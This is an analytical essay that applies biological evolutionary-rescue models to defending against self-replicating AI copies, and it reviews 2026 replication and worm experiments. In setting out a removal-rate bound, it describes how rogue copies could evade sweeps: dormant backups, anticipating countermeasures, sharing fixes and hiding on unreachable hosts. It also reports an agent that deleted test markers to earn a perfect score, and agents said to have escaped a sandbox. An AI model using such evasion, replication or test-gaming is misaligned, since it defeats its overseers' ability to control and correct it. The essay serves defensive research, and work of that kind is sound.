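# Whether critical-rate reasoning still guides defense against adaptive AI

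## Evolutionary rescue, the critical rate and self-replicating AI

Evolutionary rescue is the survival of a population that would have died out had it not adapted in time. Biologists study it in corals under warming seas, bacteria under antibiotics and insects under pesticides. Their models imply that the way to eliminate a population is to make its conditions worse faster than it can adapt. It is unclear whether this also works against AI systems that copy themselves outside human control and can redesign themselves, because biologists built the theory for organisms that have to wait for a helpful mutation.

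Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt introduced the term "evolutionary rescue" in 1995 for a population that starts to shrink after a sudden change and recovers by evolving. *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, traces the underlying worry back more than a century to drug resistance, where the aim is to prevent rescue. Conservationists hope for rescue but can rarely prove it, since they would have to show that the population would have died out without evolving. Doctors and farmers have better evidence because, as Uecker and colleagues point out, they set out to cause an extinction, often watch closely, and repeat the attempt many times. A defender against self-copying AI would, like the doctor, be trying to cause an extinction. Critical-rate reasoning is the inference that such a defender wins by making conditions worse faster than the target can adapt.

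A rogue AI population would consist of copies of an AI system that run, spread and keep themselves going without human permission. Each copy would need the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), a computer powerful enough to run them, and a way to pay for that computer or steal time on it. Researchers have begun to test AI models for the skills this would take. A variant is a copy whose weights, tools, software or behavior have changed in a way that affects how well it survives. For example, a copy that disguises its network traffic would be a variant if the disguise helped it survive. A countermeasure is any action that removes copies or makes it harder for them to run or spread, such as closing the accounts they use to rent servers. The design loop, which bacteria lack, is the cycle in which an AI system notices a threat, devises a change, tests it and spreads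 it to its copies.

Applying rescue theory to such a population is an analogy. Literature searches have found no published work that applies the critical-rate formula to AI systems, so the case for the analogy depends on how the biological models work and whether software is similar enough to the populations they describe. There are two standard models, one for conditions that worsen steadily and one for a sudden change.

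### Steady worsening

*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) describes the usual model of a steadily worsening environment. At any moment selection favors one value of a trait, the optimum, and this optimum moves at a constant speed. For example, if a bird feeds its chicks caterpillars and warming springs make the caterpillars peak earlier, the best date for laying eggs also moves earlier.

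A population that starts at the optimum hardly evolves at first, because birds that lay a little early or a little late do about equally well. So the optimum moves ahead of the average laying date. The further ahead it gets, the more the early layers out-reproduce the late ones, and the faster the average shifts. Eventually the average moves as fast as the optimum and follows it at a fixed distance, called the lag.

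Whether the population survives depends on how much the lag reduces its fitness. A small lag means somewhat fewer surviving chicks, but a large one can push the average below one surviving offspring per individual, and the population then shrinks. Kopp and Matuszewski stress that by this stage every individual is doing badly, including the best adapted, so there is no thriving minority to take over. Meanwhile, the optimum keeps moving. As the population shrinks, it also loses genetic variation, which slows its evolution and widens the lag further.

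The critical rate is the fastest sustained worsening of the environment that a population can survive by adapting. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, gave it this form:

critical rate = √(2 × r_max × γ / T) × h²σ² / |B − b|

The table explains the symbols and gives two sets of values. One set is invented and uses round numbers. The other is for great tits in Wytham Woods near Oxford, which *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation* (Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon, 2013) studied using 51 years of records.

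| Symbol | Meaning | Invented case | Great tits |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_max | yearly growth rate of a perfectly adapted population | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| γ | strength of selection: how steeply success falls as the trait departs from the optimum | 0.04 | 0.0061 |
| T | generation time in years | 1 | 1.81 |
| h²σ² | heritable variation: the trait's variance (σ²) times the share of it due to genes that offspring inherit (h²) | 0.5 | 2.62 |
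| B | how far the optimum moves for each unit of environmental change | 1 | −5.30 |
| b | plasticity: how far each individual's trait shifts for each unit of environmental change, without any evolution | 0 | −4.98 |
| Critical rate | fastest sustained change the population survives | 0.1 units a year | 0.47°C a year |

The formula combines the largest lag a population can tolerate with the speed at which it evolves at that lag. *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change* (Greenspoon and Spencer, 2021) gives both relations. In each generation the average trait moves toward the optimum by γ × h²σ² × lag, and the population grows at the rate r_max − γ × lag² / (2T). In the invented case, growth reaches zero at a lag of 5 units, because the lag then reduces growth by 0.04 × 25 / 2 = 0.5, which equals r_max. At that lag the trait evolves by 0.04 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.1 units a year. If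 the optimum moves faster than that, the lag grows past 5 and the population declines. The same calculation with symbols instead of numbers gives the formula of Chevin and colleagues.

The great tits are a useful check on it, because the inputs are real. For every degree of spring warming the birds lay about 5.0 days earlier, while the caterpillar peak moves by 5.3 days, so plasticity does most of the work and evolution has to cover only the remaining 0.3. The resulting limit of 0.47°C a year is more than fifteen times the warming of 0.030°C a year that Vedder and colleagues took as the high-emissions forecast for the site. When they set plasticity to zero the limit fell to 0.028°C, just under the forecast, and the estimated chance of extinction rose from 0.1% to 60%. (As b approaches B the critical rate climbs without limit, which matters a good deal for software.)

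These figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. *Evolutionary rescue from climate change* (Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy, 2023) uses the same formula without plasticity and halves the result, because only females lay eggs and so selection on laying date acts through half the parents. The same correction would lower the Wytham limit to about 0.24°C a year. The birds would still be safe, but leaving out a fairly ordinary fact about the species doubled the estimated limit.

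Because the reduction in growth rate is proportional to the square of the lag, only a narrow range separates survival from extinction. If the invented population's environment changes at 0.09 units a year, the population trails by 4.5 units but still grows, at a fifth of its best rate. At 0.12 units a year, it would trail by 6 units and shrink by more than 20% a year. A defender who applied the first of these pressures would see a population clearly struggling and might well conclude that the pressure was working, even though it would never drive the population extinct.

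Even pressure above the critical rate takes a long time to shrink a population, because the lag has to build up first. Uecker and colleagues give the equation for this buildup. In the invented case, at 0.12 units a year, the population would keep growing for about 89 years before it began to shrink. At double the critical rate, the delay would still be 34 years. With a generation time of one year, those are also counts of generations. The "sustained" pressure in the definition of the critical rate therefore has to last many generations, and a burst above that rate followed by a rest may achieve nothing.

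The formula also suggests which targets matter most to a defender. Halving heritable variation halves the critical rate, while halving r_max lowers it by only about 29%, because the critical rate depends on the square root of r_max. Counterintuitively, stronger selection (a larger γ) raises the critical rate, because harsh penalties for being badly adapted make a population evolve faster and keep it close to the optimum. Kopp and Matuszewski add that this benefit has a limit, because very strong selection also penalizes the ordinary spread of individuals around the average. They call weak selection under a moving optimum a "slippery slope", on which a population falls far behind the optimum before selection pulls it back.

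Real pressure seldom rises at a constant rate. Greenspoon and Spencer simulated environments that changed by the same total amount over the same time, either steadily, slowly at first or quickly at first. Both uneven patterns wiped out populations that would have survived steady change, and the fast start was the deadliest. An uneven path with the same average rate includes a stretch much faster than that average, and this stretch causes the extra extinctions. When they held the maximum speed equal instead, environments whose change slowed down were the safest of the three. For a defender who can cause only a fixed total amount of disruption, the first comparison favors causing most of it early.

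### Sudden change

Most countermeasures against software would be abrupt. When a provider closes accounts or a company patches a flaw, copies that had been doing well start to disappear. In the matching biological model, conditions change once instead of shifting continuously. The ordinary type begins to die off, and the population survives only if some variant can grow under the new conditions. When rescue happens, the total population follows a U-shaped curve, falling as the ordinary type declines and rising as the initially rare variant multiplies. Unlike a population tracking a moving optimum, this one can shrink for a while and still recover.

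The chance of rescue is

rescue probability = 1 − exp(−λ × p_est)

where λ is the expected number of rescuing variants that already exist or arise during the decline, and p_est is the probability that any one of them establishes itself. The second term is there because most rare things vanish by accident. A variant that exists as a single copy can be wiped out by bad luck however well suited it is. If each variant's fate is independent of the others', the chance that every one of them fails is exp(−λ × p_est), and rescue is whatever probability remains.

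Surviving copies produce new variants, so the number of variants depends on how many copies there are and how long they last. For a population that declines exponentially, Uecker and colleagues calculate the number of rescuing variants as the rate at which each individual produces them, times the starting population, divided by the rate of decline. Removing copies faster therefore leaves less time for a rescuing variant to arise.

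Suppose there are 10,000 rogue copies, none of which can yet withstand a new countermeasure. Each copy has a 0.00001 chance per day of producing a variant that can, and each such variant has a 50% chance of establishing itself. The removal rate is the rate at which a countermeasure removes the copies it can reach, minus the rate of new copying. At a removal rate of 1 a day, the population falls to its last copy in about nine days, λ is 0.1, and the probability of rescue is about 5%. At 0.1 a day, the decline takes three months, λ is 1, and the probability is 39%. The advice to act fast rests on this arithmetic and is sound within the model.

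Fast removal helps less when useful variants already exist. In *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, Orr and Unckless (2014) found that rescue is more likely to come from existing variants than from new mutations whenever the existing variants' starting share exceeds the mutation rate divided by the rate of decline. For the 10,000 copies under fast removal, that threshold is one in 100,000, which is less than a single copy. Adding one resistant copy, on average, to the starting population raises the probability of rescue from 5% to 42% under fast removal and from 39% to 63% under slow removal. Faster removal still lowers the probability, but no removal rate brings it below 39% in this case, because the variant was present before removal began.

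The "harder" in "faster and harder" matters here because a more severe countermeasure may stop the existing variant too, or slow its growth so much that chance will probably eliminate it. For a variant with a small advantage, Orr and Unckless put the probability of establishment at roughly twice its growth rate under the new conditions, so slowing its growth lowers that probability proportionally. Responding quickly limits how many new variants appear, and a severe response also limits how many of those are viable.

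Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, note that rescue by new mutations is possible only over a fairly narrow range of stress. Under milder stress, the population survives without evolving, and harsher stress kills it regardless. In the invented population, with no resistant copies at the start, the chance of rescue drops from 95% to 5% as the removal rate rises from about 0.017 to about 1 a day. The drop would be steeper if harsher countermeasures also left fewer changes that could defeat them, as Chevin and Bridle expect when adaptation means reaching an optimum.

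Removing the ordinary type can also help the variant, because it removes the variant's competitors. Biologists call this competitive release, and because of it Uecker and colleagues consider it unclear in general when a stronger stress makes rescue more likely and when it makes rescue less likely. Rogue copies might compete for the same poorly guarded machines. If so, a sweep that clears out the ordinary copies would free those machines for any variant it misses. The worked example holds p_est fixed, so it leaves out this effect.

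A slower decline with distinct variants falls between the sudden and the steady case. In *Adapt or perish*, Marrec and Bitbol (2020) modeled microbes whose ability to divide fades gradually until the original type must die out. Mutants that appeared late in the decline were much more likely to take over, because they were by then better suited to the conditions and had fewer of the original type to compete with. Slower deterioration also let smaller populations, or ones with rarer mutations, escape extinction. This agrees with the arithmetic for the rogue copies and is the theoretical basis for the warning against tightening pressure gradually, which laboratory experiments have tested directly.

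### Putting software into the models

The sudden-change formula applies to software more easily than the other formula because each of its quantities has a clear meaning there. A defender could in principle count copies, measure how fast they disappear and estimate how often a useful variant appears, though none of this would be simple.

Calculating a critical rate also requires a trait that varies by degrees and has an optimum that shifts with the environment. One might choose how often a copy changes servers, with the best frequency rising as hosting companies scan their machines more often. Heritability (h²) would be close to one, since a digital copy inherits everything. But exact copying also keeps the trait's variance (σ²) close to zero unless something introduces differences, and with no variation the critical rate is zero. The result therefore depends on what produces the differences,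 which the formula leaves out because Chevin and colleagues assume that variation stays constant. They also assume an isolated population that cannot move somewhere better, and say that the model best suits species that are hemmed in by barriers or slow to spread, whereas a rogue copy could change countries in the time it takes to transfer a file.

Biologists face a milder version of the same difficulty. A review of the formula's prospects for mosquitoes, *How will mosquitoes adapt to climate warming?*, found virtually no estimates of how heritable their heat tolerance is or how its optimum shifts with temperature, even though mosquitoes are among the most closely studied insects. According to the review, the model can still identify conditions under which adaptation is highly unlikely, even with incomplete inputs. Uecker and colleagues give that view qualified support, reporting that experiments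 broadly agree with rescue theory but that few studies have fitted a model closely to an experiment and compared the numbers. If the theory is useful against software, it is more plausibly for identifying such conditions than for forecasting when a given population will collapse.

The supply of variants is the hardest part of the sudden-change model to apply to self-replicating AI. In the model, new variants arise by accident in individual copies, so removing nine-tenths of the copies also removes nine-tenths of the supply. But in a design loop, one copy could devise a change and send it to all the others, so a defender who removed nine-tenths of the copies might not slow the work at all.

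## What remains of the critical rate when variants are designed

A target's ability to redesign itself helps it in both models. It raises the critical rate mainly by increasing plasticity, b, the amount by which individuals adjust without evolving, and it raises the rescue probability by increasing λ, the expected number of rescuing variants.

### Adjusting without evolving

The hypothetical population in the steady-worsening model had a critical rate of 0.1 units a year when its members could not adjust. The formula divides by |B − b|, the part of the required response that evolution must still supply. If individuals supply nine-tenths of the response (b = 0.9, with B = 1), the critical rate rises to 1 unit a year, and at b = 0.99 it reaches 10. As b approaches B, the rate grows without limit, so a defender has no target speed.

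The critical rate rises most when b is already high. Raising b from 0 to 0.1 increases the critical rate only from 0.1 to 0.11, while raising b from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the rate. Greenspoon and Spencer's simulations show the same pattern, and in them only a nearly perfect adjustment in every generation spared a population from having to evolve.

A rogue copy that reads a warning about its account and moves to another host is adjusting in this sense. It already had this ability, so it needs no new variant. A general-purpose AI system might have a b close to B for any countermeasure that resembles situations in its training data, and the critical rate is not a useful guide for those countermeasures. Design could also supply the heritable variation that exact copying lacks, and the critical rate rises in proportion to that variation.

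In Chevin and colleagues' model, however, maintaining the machinery that senses a change and responds to it lowers r_max. If this penalty is large enough, the critical rate peaks at an intermediate plasticity and then falls. Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV*, let plasticity itself evolve in simulated populations. Under steady change, plasticity with no fitness penalty always reduced extinction, whereas plasticity with a penalty could increase it. For rogue copies, the penalty would be computing time spent watching for threats instead of copying or earning money. It would have to be very large to help a defender much, because the critical rate depends on the square root of r_max. To cancel the tenfold gain at b = 0.9, the penalty would have to cut r_max a hundredfold.

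The range over which plasticity works matters more. Chevin and colleagues assume that each unit of environmental change always produces the same adjustment, but they expect many real responses to level off in extreme conditions, and they note that biologists know little about responses outside the usual range. The critical rate therefore grows without limit only within the range where plasticity works. For a faster version of a familiar countermeasure, b may be close to B, while for an unfamiliar one it may be close to zero. Novelty, which the formula has no term for, could then matter more to a defender than speed.

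### A larger supply of variants

In the example of 10,000 rogue copies, a removal rate of 1 a day held the probability of rescue to about 5%. If design makes useful variants a hundred times as common, λ rises from 0.1 to 10. Each variant still has a 50% chance of establishing itself, so λ × p_est rises from 0.05 to 5, and the probability of rescue at the same removal rate exceeds 99%. To bring it back to 5%, the defender would have to remove copies a hundred times as fast, halving their number every ten minutes.

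Organisms can also increase their own supply of variants, but the harmful mutations that come with it limit the benefit. *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue* (Tuffaha and Wahl, 2025) models mutators, which are lineages with an unusually high mutation rate. The model assumes that one mutation in 5,000 would rescue the population and that growth slows as mutations become more frequent, stopping at one per genome per generation. Mutators raised the chance of rescue by up to 40% in the cases examined, but where mutation was already frequent, the added burden outweighed the benefit. A design loop includes a test, so an AI system can discard most bad changes before they spread. Testing weakens the limit for software but does not quite remove it, since tests take time and a test against live defenses may expose the copy that runs it.

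*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speeds of selection, learning and design. In its model, each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. A population grows fastest when the share choosing each action matches that action's chance of success. Lo and Zhao changed one action's chance of success from 40% to 60% and counted the generations until the growth lost to outdated behavior fell to 1% of its starting level.

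With selection alone, and one individual in 10,000 already suited to the new odds, this took about 145 generations. When individuals could also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing the improvement on, it took 22 generations. When they could also try out one modification of themselves per generation, which closed up to half of the gap, it took 6.2.

Most of the 145 generations pass before the rare suited lineage becomes common, a delay that Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. In their model, which leaves out mutation, selection alone never succeeds if no suited individual exists at the start. Learning and design have no such penalty. So a defender who strikes before any suited variant exists gains a lot against a population that relies on selection, but much less against one that can design variants.

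Trying ten modifications per generation instead of one cut the time only from 6.2 generations to 3.9. Because no single attempt can close more than half of the gap, even unlimited search would less than double the long-run rate of improvement. If a single attempt could close the whole gap, the gain from more search would have no ceiling, but it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

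The model overstates the advantage of design in one respect, since every modification points in the right direction and only its size is random. It also measures time in generations rather than hours, and the population can't die out during the search. The ranking is therefore more informative than the numbers. For a defender, the important quantity is the number of copies still running when the search succeeds.

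### A bound based on the design delay

The bound that follows is an original illustration built on the sudden-change model, not a published result. It rests on the design delay, L, which is the time one design loop takes, from the first sign of a countermeasure to working variants in the field. Until L has passed there are no new variants, and every copy that the countermeasure can reach keeps disappearing at the removal rate, k. Of N₀ reachable copies, the expected number left is

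copies left at time L = N₀ × exp(−k × L)

This is less than one only if k × L exceeds ln N₀. For 10,000 copies, ln N₀ is about 9.2, so slightly more than 13 halvings have to fit into the design delay. The defender must therefore remove half of the remaining copies every 5.4 hours if the loop takes three days, or every 4.5 minutes if it takes one hour.

The table gives the longest halving time that meets the bound for other delays and population sizes.

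| Design delay | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 25 hours | 12.6 hours | 8.4 hours |
| Three days | 10.8 hours | 5.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| One day | 3.6 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| One hour | 9 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 3 minutes |

A population of 1,000,000 needs removal only one and a half times as fast as a population of 10,000, but halving the delay L doubles the required removal rate. Catching an outbreak early therefore doesn't compensate for a target that redesigns itself in an hour, though it is still worthwhile for other reasons.

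The removal rate of 1 a day looked adequate against accidental variants but is much too low against designed ones. It would leave about 500 of the 10,000 copies to receive the new variant after a three-day loop, and about 9,600 after a one-hour loop.

Even meeting the bound exactly does not guarantee extinction. If copies disappear independently and none is replaced, an expected count of one survivor leaves a 63% chance that at least one copy remains. Reducing that chance to 5% takes between 17 and 18 halvings over a three-day loop, or one every 4.1 hours.

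Missing the bound, however, does not mean that the population escapes. The variant may fail in the field, or the defender may change the countermeasure before the variant spreads. The bound is therefore a bounding heuristic, a rule of thumb that marks the limit of what is possible without predicting what will happen.

Because k and L are multiplied together, doubling the delay helps the defender as much as doubling the removal rate. A defender might lengthen the delay by concealing what triggers removal. Lo and Zhao modeled a population whose search aims at the wrong behavior, and found that more search only brought it to that behavior sooner. If a hosting company were tracing rogue copies by their payments, but the copies concluded that their network traffic was giving them away, they would use a whole loop to disguise traffic. By definition, L ends only when a variant works, so a target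 that takes one day per attempt and finds the cause on its third attempt has a design delay of three days.

### Where the bound fails

The bound assumes that copies start adapting only once they see the countermeasure. Copies that expect it can start sooner, and each hour of head start shortens L by an hour. If copies with a three-day loop learn of a sweep two days ahead, the defender has one day left and must halve their number every 1.8 hours instead of every 5.4. With three days' notice, the defender has no time left and the bound no longer gives a usable rate.

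Copies may get that notice without a leak, because the likeliest countermeasures, such as hosting companies closing accounts, are easy to guess. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in 2026 that AI could begin to evolve outside human control. According to an article on the technology site Stuff, they argue that a large language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find and incorporate the code for them. A defender can regain part of the delay by preparing in secret and giving no warning, but would also have to choose a countermeasure that is hard to guess.

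The most damaging failure is probably a variant that already works when removal begins, since it needs no time to be designed. It may also be the most common. *Evolutionary rescue*, a review from 2014, reports that conservation biologists and medical researchers independently concluded that most rescue comes from such variants over a wide range of conditions, especially when the original type declines quickly and the variant had only a small fitness disadvantage beforehand. The review adds that theorists have analyzed a limited set of scenarios and that experimental tests are scarce.

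Both of those conditions would probably hold for rogue AI. The defender is trying to cause a fast decline, and Tuffaha and Wahl found that mutators already present accounted for a growing share of rescues as the environment changed faster. *Soft Selective Sweeps in Evolutionary Rescue* (2017) points out that resistant mutants may be missing when treatment begins because the mutation was very harmful beforehand. Doctors benefit from that, but a defender against software may not, because keeping an unused file of alternative code takes almost no resources.

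Removing copies faster cannot restore this premise. If ten prepared copies each have an even chance of establishing themselves, the probability of rescue is above 99% no matter how quickly the others disappear. The defender has to make the prepared copies fail, perhaps by combining very different countermeasures. If 1% of 10,000 copies happened to withstand each of two countermeasures, about 100 would survive either one alone and about one would survive both. This assumes that the two kinds of resistance are independent, which is reasonable when resistance arises by chance but much less so when copies prepare deliberately.

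Dormant backups cause a different problem, because a countermeasure that finds copies by their activity will miss stored weights that are not running. The bound still describes the running copies, but even after all of them are removed, the population can regrow from a backup. If a single backup restarts and the number of running copies doubles once a day, 10,000 copies will be running again in a little over 13 days.

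The defender can recover much of this loss by keeping the countermeasure in force. A stored copy cannot run a design loop. Unless someone saved an improved version, it comes back as the old, vulnerable type, and the defender has a full design delay to find one copy instead of 10,000. The copy also needs a scheduled task, another program or a person to restart it, and investigators can look for these. But they cannot safely declare the population extinct just because no copies are running.

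Coverage limits the bound even when nothing is dormant. The unreachable share, f, is the fraction of copies that a countermeasure cannot touch, however long it runs. These might be copies on private hardware or in a country whose authorities do not cooperate. If N₀ now counts every copy, the expected number left at time L is

N₀ × [(1 − f) × exp(−k × L) + f]

If 1% of 10,000 copies are unreachable, 100 survive however fast the defender removes the rest. If the defender halves the number of reachable copies every 10.8 hours during a three-day loop, about 200 copies remain in total. Doubling that speed would leave 101, and any further increase could remove only about one more. To expect fewer than one unreachable copy, the defender must be able to reach more than 99.99% of the population.

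The survivors also have as much time as they need to study the countermeasure, and they can send what they learn to copies elsewhere. The defender can only respond by extending the countermeasure's reach to more providers and governments. How far this has succeeded is an empirical question.

The last premise concerns how quickly copies share a fix. If every surviving copy had to work out its own, many would fail, and a defender who narrowly missed the bound would still have a good chance of eliminating the rest. If one copy can send a working fix to all the others at once, every copy left at time L survives. Instant sharing therefore leaves the threshold at k × L but removes the defender's margin for error.

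Sharing warnings is worse for the defender, because the loop then starts for every copy when the first one notices something. Suppose ten hosting companies run the same sweep one after another over ten days, against copies with a three-day loop. Copies at the fourth company and beyond could have the fix before the sweep reaches them. Sweeping every company at once would restore the full delay. Blocking the copies' communication would also help, if the defender can find the channel. A shared fix also makes the survivors alike, so a single flaw in it may expose all of them.

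### Selection or design

The bound deals with designed variants. Whether AI systems would adapt by design or by natural selection, and whether the difference matters, has been actively disputed since April 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a paper on "evolvable AI" by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and Steels, who founded an AI laboratory. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They write that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

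They expect such evolution to be fast because, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could inherit improvements acquired during use and could change by design instead of waiting for random mutations. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming."

Müller and colleagues treat design as speeding up evolution. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, think design turns evolution into a different kind of process, one that is less Darwinian the more foresight directs it. They also regard today's AI as domesticated, because companies and customers choose which systems continue and mostly choose obedient ones.

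Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, turned this argument against the PNAS paper. The essay also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and PNAS ran a condensed version as a commentary. Boudry argues that a drive for self-preservation or dominance does not come with intelligence and has to be programmed or produced by thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs, for example, have far surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control.

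One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the better versions produce the next generation. Müller and colleagues see it as edging toward an ecosystem scenario. Boudry calls it breeding because its designers chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answered that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders of complex AI can judge only how a system behaves, not how it works inside, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry granted the point in *What Does AI Want?* but noted that dog breeders worked in the same ignorance for millennia. A case that Lo and Zhao describe favors the reply. Although people fully controlled the selection, one agent bred by the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that testers used to detect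 made-up reports of tool use.

The two sides are closer on the case that concerns a defender, where copies are already reproducing without supervision. Boudry thinks such a release will probably happen one day, through accident or malice, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also accepts the PNAS paper's comparison with antibiotics, in which any incomplete control selects for the ability to evade it, and he concludes that such a population would be very hard to stamp out.

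But Boudry expects a long arms race, not a catastrophe, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and computer viruses have never overwhelmed the people who fight them. By his own reasoning, the parasites are weak evidence, because if foresight makes a process less Darwinian, we can't learn much from organisms without foresight about how a contest with a designer would end. He acknowledges one exception, the large mammals that early humans hunted to extinction, and replies that rogue AI would face well-behaved AI systems instead of dumb animals. The virus comparison is stronger, since people design both the viruses and the defenses, although human programmers have determined the pace so far.

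Müller and colleagues' reliance on selection also needs qualifying. Antibiotics select for resistance whether or not any bacterium detects the drug. To design around a countermeasure, copies have to notice it and identify its cause, but they don't need many failures to learn from. Concealing a countermeasure therefore slows design but not selection.

Both processes can also run at once. When Lo and Zhao gave their searching population the wrong target, selection among lineages still corrected the population as a whole, though this could be extremely slow. The correction was possible only because a few members had the right behavior from the start and kept it.

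A defender thus has to satisfy both the delay bound and the rescue formula. In the worked example, the delay bound requires a removal rate of about 3.1 a day against a three-day design loop. At that rate, accidental variants rescue the population less than 2% of the time. If a 5% chance of rescue is the acceptable limit, the delay bound is therefore the stricter requirement. The rescue formula would be stricter only if a design loop took longer than about nine days, in which case the original advice from rescue theory would still largely hold.

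For a defender, the length of the loop therefore matters more than whether AI evolution counts as Darwinian. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other machines, but concede that this ability did not come from evolution. Boudry replies that current systems have no stake in their own survival and want only what people program into them.

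A reader objected under Boudry's essay that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no malice or ego involved. The incident suggests that AI agents can get around controls without an evolved drive to survive, and the delay bound assumes only that they can get around controls. The incident does not show such a drive, and Boudry may well be right about where such drives come from.

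In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal, Rana and Singh (2026) object that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For a defender, the design delay is an obvious candidate for such a threshold, because researchers can time how long an AI agent takes to notice an obstacle, devise a way around it and get the new version running.

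## How fast AI agents can change themselves

The replication experiments of 2026 timed how fast AI agents copy themselves onto machines with no active defense, so the design delay has to be inferred from them and from other work. The delay depends on which of four ways an AI system changes. A plausible first guess is that it takes seconds to minutes to change its behavior within a task, minutes to days to rewrite its tools and the software around it, hours to days to adjust its weights through further training (known as fine-tuning), and months to be replaced by a newly trained model.

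The evidence changes both ends of that guess. Agents have needed most of an hour, and sometimes days, to get past unfamiliar obstacles. A rogue population could also skip the months of training by downloading a model someone else has trained. For any countermeasure, L is the duration of the fastest loop that can defeat it. Copies might get around a blocked address by behaving differently, while a detector that recognizes a model's writing style might keep working until they retrain.

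### What the replication experiments measured

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the skills that self-replication requires, such as obtaining computers and copying weights. They concluded that none posed a credible threat, though the models succeeded at many of the tasks.

A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at the security lab Palisade Research combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told an agent to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there, with the software the model needs to act. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, varying the model, the wording of the instruction and the server's weakness. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model (one whose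 weights anyone can download). The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

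Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-center GPU, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs. In one test it started in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India, finding a different weakness each time. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, an average of about 54 minutes each. Across the study, a copy took between 30 and 60 minutes.

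The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software and a powerful enough GPU, and the agent knew its address in advance. Most open-weight runs still failed. Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 19% of runs at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though each server also had a different flaw to find.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, in a larger, isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The worm took about five days to reach half the network.

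Here too, the conditions favored the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach all the others, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers had also given the worm ready-made tools for installing copies of itself. Its reasoning ran on a shared pool of GPUs, so a real worm that had to capture its own GPUs might spread more slowly.

Anthropic's experiments used much cheaper hardware. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from copying themselves across household devices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. None of the boxes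 had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it slowly.

In a separate test, Zhou and Freeman planted an AI worm on one of eight simulated devices. When the worm ran on GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They expect such a replicator to take days to double its numbers and to be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off.

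Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the devices required no password. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper acknowledges that the missing password makes its results an upper bound and that a full rogue replicator does not exist yet.

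Kurtzer's objection is fair about breaking in, but it applies less to another of Anthropic's results, in which a 9-billion-parameter model got AI software running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Working out how to use an unfamiliar device is closer to adapting than entering an unsecured system is.

### Copying speed and adapting speed

In the delay bound, faster copying lowers k, while faster adapting shortens L.

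Palisade's public simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the study. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve simulated hours. Starting from a single agent, that is one doubling about every 53 minutes, which Palisade calls an upper limit. A defender would have to halve such a population every 53 minutes to stop it from growing.

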